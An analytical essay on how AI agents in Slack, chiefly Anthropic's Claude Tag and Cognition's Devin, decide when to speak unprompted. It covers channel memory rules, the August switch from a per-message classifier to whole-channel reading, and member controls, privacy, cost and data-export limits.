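Outside users have praised Devin in Slack without testing this claim. Before Cognition published its account, a user who switches between customer support, product decisions and design wrote on Char's blog that they liked handing Devin a task, forgetting about it and getting a notification when it was done. *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) quotes Hari Subbaraj of Modal, a customer, who welcomed waking up to good investigations that nobody had asked for, though Cognition chose that quotation for its own announcement. Both users valued an agent that works without constant conversation,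 but neither compared a talkative Devin with a quieter one.

Cognition could make that comparison by using the old behaviour in some channels and the new behaviour in others, with the same model in both. Its harness already receives mute commands and thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company would need to count these per message Devin posts, because an agent that posts half as often will get fewer complaints even if people trust it no more.

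## Claude Tag: from judging single messages to reading the whole channel

Cognition made Devin quieter by changing its instructions and the software around the model. Anthropic makes both Claude Tag, its Slack agent, and the models it runs on, so it could also change what decides when Claude Tag speaks. In August 2026, it replaced the small classifier that had made this decision with Claude itself, and gave Claude much more of the channel to read. Anthropic reported that the decisions became about 30% better but didn't say how it measured the improvement.

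### One Claude for each channel

Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per channel, which everyone there shares. In an example from the user guide, Jordan asks Claude which launch tasks are still open. Four minutes later a colleague, Sam, tells it to include some vendor quotes, and Claude adds them to the same report. Sam doesn't have to mention Claude, because it is already working in that thread. The old Claude app needed a new mention for each follow-up.

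Claude has its own accounts for the tools it uses. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that an assistant for one person can use that person's access, but a shared agent serves many people. Administrators therefore decide what Claude can reach in each channel, and everyone in the channel gets the same access. If an administrator connects the sales database to a channel, people there without a login for it can still query it through Claude.

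Nobody could tell who was responsible for the actions of Soapbox's first shared agent. Anthropic gave administrators a log of what Claude has done and who requested each task. Claude's replies about a task also carry a label, such as "Claude [debugging a failing deploy]", which distinguishes them from remarks it makes on its own initiative.

The launch announcement presented Claude's initiative as optional. If a company enabled "ambient" behaviour, Claude would pass on relevant news and follow up on tasks with no recent activity. As of December, Claude by default reads untagged messages and replies to some of them.

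Claude Tag is still in public beta and works only in Slack, on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. It launched with Opus 4.8. Teams can now choose among several Opus and Sonnet models for each thread or channel, and the footer of every reply shows which model was used. A channel set to the latest Opus moves to new versions automatically, so if a team's agent starts behaving differently, the footer is a good place to look first.

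### Memory that belongs to a place

Claude keeps notes on each channel, including who is responsible for what and what the team has decided. It also keeps workspace notes, which it can read in every channel but add to only from public ones. Anyone in a channel can ask Claude what it remembers about that channel and have it correct mistakes, whereas users of Google's Team Agent could not find out what had changed in its memory.

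These rules give much the same results as the audience rule that Liu proposed for personal agents. Claude can use what it learns in a public channel elsewhere, because colleagues could already read it, but it can use what it learns in a private channel only in that channel. As under Liu's rule, Claude can't use a sensitive explanation from the managers' private channel to act more tactfully in the team's channel.

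Anthropic promised at the launch that a Claude set up for sales would not pass its memories to one set up for engineering. The current rules guarantee this only if the sales channel is private. In a public sales channel, Claude could save a workspace note that it then reads in the engineering channel. If the team later makes the sales channel private, the workspace notes stay shared until an Owner deletes them.

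### Two messages that call for action only together

Before August, a lightweight classifier looked at each new message by itself and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this design with two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are investigating the same bug. Priya has a theory, Devon has the evidence for it, and neither has a free hour to check. Neither of their messages asks for anything, so the classifier decides both times that Claude should not act.

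Suppose Priya writes, "Maybe checkout breaks when the price cache expires, every hour on the hour." Later, Devon posts, "Checkout errors again, at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00." Given both messages, the obvious test is to turn off the cache and see whether the errors stop.

The classifier's silence was reasonable both times. Engineers suggest theories all the time. If matching evidence turns up for one theory in twenty, an agent that reads only Priya's message should put the chance that an investigation is worthwhile at about 5%. That is far below the 80% it would need if an unwanted investigation did four times as much harm as a wanted one did good. A more capable classifier would have stayed silent too, because the information that would change its decision is in Devon's message.

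Reading one message at a time can also cause unwanted replies. If Jin has promised in another message to redo the Harlow slides, a classifier that can't see that promise might prompt Claude to offer a fix.

### The four choices

Claude now decides from the channel's recent messages, its notes and any standing instructions. The situations in the last column are partly invented.

| Choice | When it fits | In Priya and Devon's channel |
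|---|---|---|
| Reply | The answer is short, easy to check and new to the channel | A colleague asks when the errors began, and an earlier message gives the time |
| Start work in a thread | The matter needs investigation | Claude tests Priya's theory against Devon's evidence |
| Add to work under way | The message bears on a task Claude already has | Devon reports another error, and Claude passes it to the investigation |
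| Say nothing | Nobody needs anything from Claude | Devon thanks Priya for the idea |

In Anthropic's example, Claude makes the second choice and brings both engineers into the thread. The third choice prevents duplicate investigations, much as Devin's triage agent does. Claude also reads messages from other bots but answers them only if they mention it, which should prevent most of the endless exchanges that Every's agents had.

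By December, Claude had less freedom to start work than the August example suggests. Anthropic now tells users that Claude begins an investigation after an untagged message only if somebody in the channel has asked it to pick up that kind of work. Priya and Devon's channel may have had such an instruction. Without one, Claude can offer to help in a line everyone sees or on a card only one person sees. The card has buttons to accept or decline and expires after a day.

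The private card is similar to the unobtrusive question that Horvitz described. One person can decline it without anyone else having to know that Claude offered.

Claude also gives a short unprompted answer only if it already has the answer from the channel's history or its notes. If Jin had replaced the Harlow slides and said so in the channel, Claude could correct Owen. If Jin had uploaded the file without saying so, Claude would have to look for it, which it wouldn't do unless somebody had asked it to handle such questions.

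Even after the change, Claude receives only some of the messages when somebody mentions it partway through a long thread. In *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, Todorova (2026) describes how Hema Thanki, who works in product marketing at Anthropic, asked Claude to turn a thread of more than 15 messages into a document for customers. The draft had the wrong emphasis because Claude had worked from a truncated thread. Somebody who knew the discussion less well might have sent that draft out, but Thanki noticed the problem, pasted in the fuller context, and had a version ready for review after 45 minutes and four drafts.

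### How Claude decides to stay quiet

Anthropic wrote in announcing the change that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." In Horvitz's terms, this puts the probability threshold for speaking above 0.5.

Anthropic grades Claude's choices in each channel against a rubric that includes how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better placed to respond. The last criterion would count heavily against Meta AI's reply in the education forum. Koala scored its replies mainly on what they would add. Anthropic did not publish the full rubric or say whether people or a model do the grading.

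Claude also records whether people in a channel act on its unprompted replies or ignore them, and replies less where they ignore them. Liu and colleagues had proposed this kind of learning from feedback for Inner Thoughts. But people can use a reply without reacting to it. For example, if Claude told Owen that the new slides were ready, he might open them without responding.

Claude stops reading a channel when it has had nothing to add for long enough. In the summer, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude turned off its unprompted replies when a channel no longer contained questions it could answer or tasks it could pick up. Under the current rules, it stops after about 100 top-level messages without posting, or after ten days in which it hasn't posted and nobody has mentioned it. A mention starts it again.

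Anthropic's rule suits a work channel better than the silence factor in Inner Thoughts, but it can switch Claude off in channels where it is needed only occasionally. If one message in 20 gives Claude something to post, the chance of 100 messages in a row giving it nothing is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If only one message in 200 does, the chance is about 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰). In a channel with 200 messages a day, Claude would then often stop reading before its one chance that day to contribute something useful.

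Claude posts no notice when it stops reading a channel, so its colleagues can't tell whether it has stopped or has nothing to add. Anthropic exempts channels that teams have attached to on-call work, where a missed message could be serious.

### Controls for members

Anyone in a channel can normally make Claude quieter or remove it.

| What a member wants to stop | How | What continues |
|---|---|---|
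| Replies in one thread | Tell Claude there to respond only when mentioned, or use `!mute` | Replies elsewhere in the channel |
| Unprompted replies to the channel | Choose "Only when @-mentioned", or ask Claude to do so | Replies in threads Claude has already joined |
| Private suggestions | Mute them for a week | Suggestions to other people |
| Everything | Type `/remove @Claude` | Nothing in that channel |

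In the summer version, members quieted Claude across a whole channel by asking it to remember to respond only when mentioned. That is now a software setting, so it no longer depends on the model following a note.

Administrators can lock this setting and restrict the removal command. To make Claude wait for a mention throughout the company, they must change each channel separately. A thumbs-down on a reply mutes Claude for the entire thread, so a person who only meant to mark a bad answer may accidentally silence it for colleagues who still need it.

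Members can change what Claude does as well as how often it speaks. Anthropic warns that Claude "won't guess" how a channel wants it to behave, and suggests telling it, for instance, to keep replies to three sentences unless someone asks for detail. Molly Villagra, a lawyer at Anthropic, set up a channel where Claude checks marketing material before a person does. In one review, Claude raised three points and then resolved one itself using internal documents. Villagra told it to try to resolve every point this way in future, and Claude added the request to its instructions for the channel. Every Friday, it now also proposes changes to those instructions for Villagra to approve or reject.

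### What "roughly 30% better" could mean

Anthropic's figure covers both when Claude should respond unprompted and when it should stay silent. The company did not publish the starting level, how many channels or decisions it tested, or how much each kind of error fell.

"30% better" could describe very different agents. Suppose that in the imaginary channel, where 10 of the 200 daily messages deserve a reply, the old classifier handled 90% of each group correctly. That means 19 unwanted replies a day and one message that should have had a reply but didn't. If "30% better" means 30% fewer errors of each kind, Claude now posts about 13 unwanted replies a day and 9 wanted ones, so most of its replies are still unwanted. If it means 30% more correct decisions, the old classifier was right at most 77% of the time, because a 30% increase from there reaches 100%. If it means a 30% higher average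 score on the rubric, nobody outside Anthropic can convert it into a number of replies.

An agent that never spoke in this channel would be right 95% of the time, so even a precise figure for correct decisions could mislead. Customers would learn more from separate rates for unwanted replies and missed replies, measured on the same messages before and after the change.

No independent evaluation of the change appears to exist. Anthropic reports that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code, but that figure shows how much work people give the agent, not whether it speaks at the right moments. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's Jaime DeLanghe says of AI tools in general that usage figures show adoption, but connecting adoption to better results takes "a lot of leaps of faith".

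### Better models or fuller context

The August change replaced a lightweight classifier that read one message with a more capable model that reads many. Either difference could have improved the decisions. Anthropic's *Release notes* also date the release of a new model, Opus 5, to 24 July, three weeks before the announcement. Anthropic described Opus 5 as "thoughtful and proactive". It did not say which models it compared to get the 30% figure.

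Developers at Anthropic think that newer models have better judgement. In July, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison that their team had cut the standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 80% for its most capable models. Older models still get the full version. The team had found that examples made newer models less creative and that lists of prohibitions could confuse them, especially when a prohibition conflicted with a user's request.

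Wu gave the example of a rule telling Claude to always verify changes to the part of a program that users see. The rule was usually right, but excessive when someone only wanted a few words replaced. The team rewrote it to explain why checking usually matters and to ask for it after larger changes. OpenAI gives similar advice in a guide that Willison quotes. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, shorter instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15%.

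A chat agent might benefit in the same way. Devin's instructions require silence, and a capable model might do better with an explanation of who reads the channel and how interruptions affect them. It could then recognise that one line about Jin's slides is worth posting. But Wu and Shihipar were describing a coding agent, a month before the August change. Their team also gave the models more context at the same time as it removed instructions, so their experience doesn't separate the two causes either.

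The example of Priya and Devon is the clearest case for context, because no model could have found Devon's evidence in Priya's message. Thanki's document also improved after Claude received the missing part of the thread, though Thanki had corrected other things as well. But context only helps if the model can use it. A weak model might read both engineers' messages and not notice that every error fell on the hour. With more to comment on, it might also interrupt more often.

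Tessl stresses both causes in its introduction to a podcast about how Anthropic built Claude Tag. It treats trust in agents as a result of what the models can do, and says choosing the context is the harder half of building an agent.

To separate the effect of the new model from that of the fuller context, Anthropic would have to test both the old and new models with a single message and with the whole channel. Suppose the old model was right in 60 cases out of 100 with one message and 65 with the channel, and the new model in 62 and 80. Seeing the whole channel would then add 5 correct decisions with the old model and 18 with the new one. Most of the total gain of 20 would come from combining the new model with the whole channel, so it would make little sense to credit either one with a fixed share.

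Wang and colleagues kept the models the same and varied how much of a chat they saw. The models chose much better moments to speak when they saw the whole chat, but that included later messages, which a live agent can't read.

### Asking people to work where agents can read

An agent can use fuller context only if people write it down somewhere the agent can reach. The day after the launch, Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) advised companies to make new channels public within the organisation and to record every decision in channels, documents and meeting notes. DeLanghe recommends public channels by default, because agents can't see what is said in private ones. Wu told Willison that Claude Tag works best when most of a company's channels are public.

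People benefit from this too, because new employees can read how a team reached its decisions and colleagues can learn how to use an agent by watching one another. Wu said Anthropic was still working out how several people should steer the same session, but that employees had picked up the social norms by observation. Shihipar thought working in front of colleagues also improved how people used Claude.

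DeLanghe recognises that once a company has private channels for sensitive subjects, people still turn to private messages mainly because they are uncomfortable showing unfinished work. DeLanghe asks colleagues to receive rough drafts in good faith. That may ease people's worries about their colleagues, but some of Google's employees had moved to private chats to get away from Team Agent itself.

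Anthropic suggests setting a few broad security boundaries and letting information flow freely inside each one, so that nobody has to decide who may see each document. This also makes the rules clear to both agents and people. But it would not have stopped Team Agent from sharing the unfinished poster, because that happened inside such a boundary.

Two of the three Anthropic employees in Todorova's account, Thanki and Steph Soderborg, each have a private channel for some of their work with Claude. Claude can search public channels from there, so both benefit from what their colleagues post publicly while keeping their own requests in these channels out of view. If everyone did the same, Claude would have less public material to search.

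Anthropic also advises teams to protect people's attention from agents. One of its engineering leaders taught agents to ask their questions all at once, remind people of the necessary background, and limit how many items each person receives. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages from other agents should reach a person. Teams also give agents more autonomy one kind of task at a time, after repeated successes. This suits agents like Team Agent, whose abilities are uneven.

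### Privacy, cost and dependence

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* that companies were worried about leaks of sensitive data and the cost of AI. Anthropic replied that administrators could tightly control what Claude could access in each channel, and Wu suggested using private messages for personnel data.

Those controls don't determine how long Anthropic keeps what Claude has read. Gadget Review's *Claude Tag Turns Slack Into an AI-Powered Company Brain* raised this question along with employees' privacy. Anthropic stores a transcript of each session, including messages that other people wrote in the conversation. A message deleted in Slack stays in any transcript that already contains it. Companies on the Enterprise plan can have inactive sessions deleted automatically after at least 30 days, but the Team plan has no such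 setting. On either plan, a company can't delete a single thread's transcript itself but can ask Anthropic to do it.

Administrators have no page that shows what individual employees write to Claude, but Enterprise companies can read the transcripts through a programming interface for compliance checks if they have enabled it.

Companies pay for work in channels by usage, up to a limit they set. Reading more of the channel increases usage, but Anthropic does not currently count the extra text towards their bills or limits. An agent that reread the last 100 messages before each decision would read about a hundred times as much as the old classifier, although software can reuse some of the processing. If Anthropic started charging for this, a company with busy channels would pay mostly for decisions not to reply.

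The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a different objection, which alphasignalai describes in *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership*. The more Claude Tag learns about how a company works, the more switching to another product resembles losing a coworker. alphasignalai points out in Anthropic's favour that people can ask Claude what it remembers and correct it. But the memory still isn't easy to move, because Anthropic leaves Claude Tag's memory and transcripts out of the data that companies can export. An Owner can open the memory files and could presumably copy them by hand, though another company's agent might not use them in the same way.
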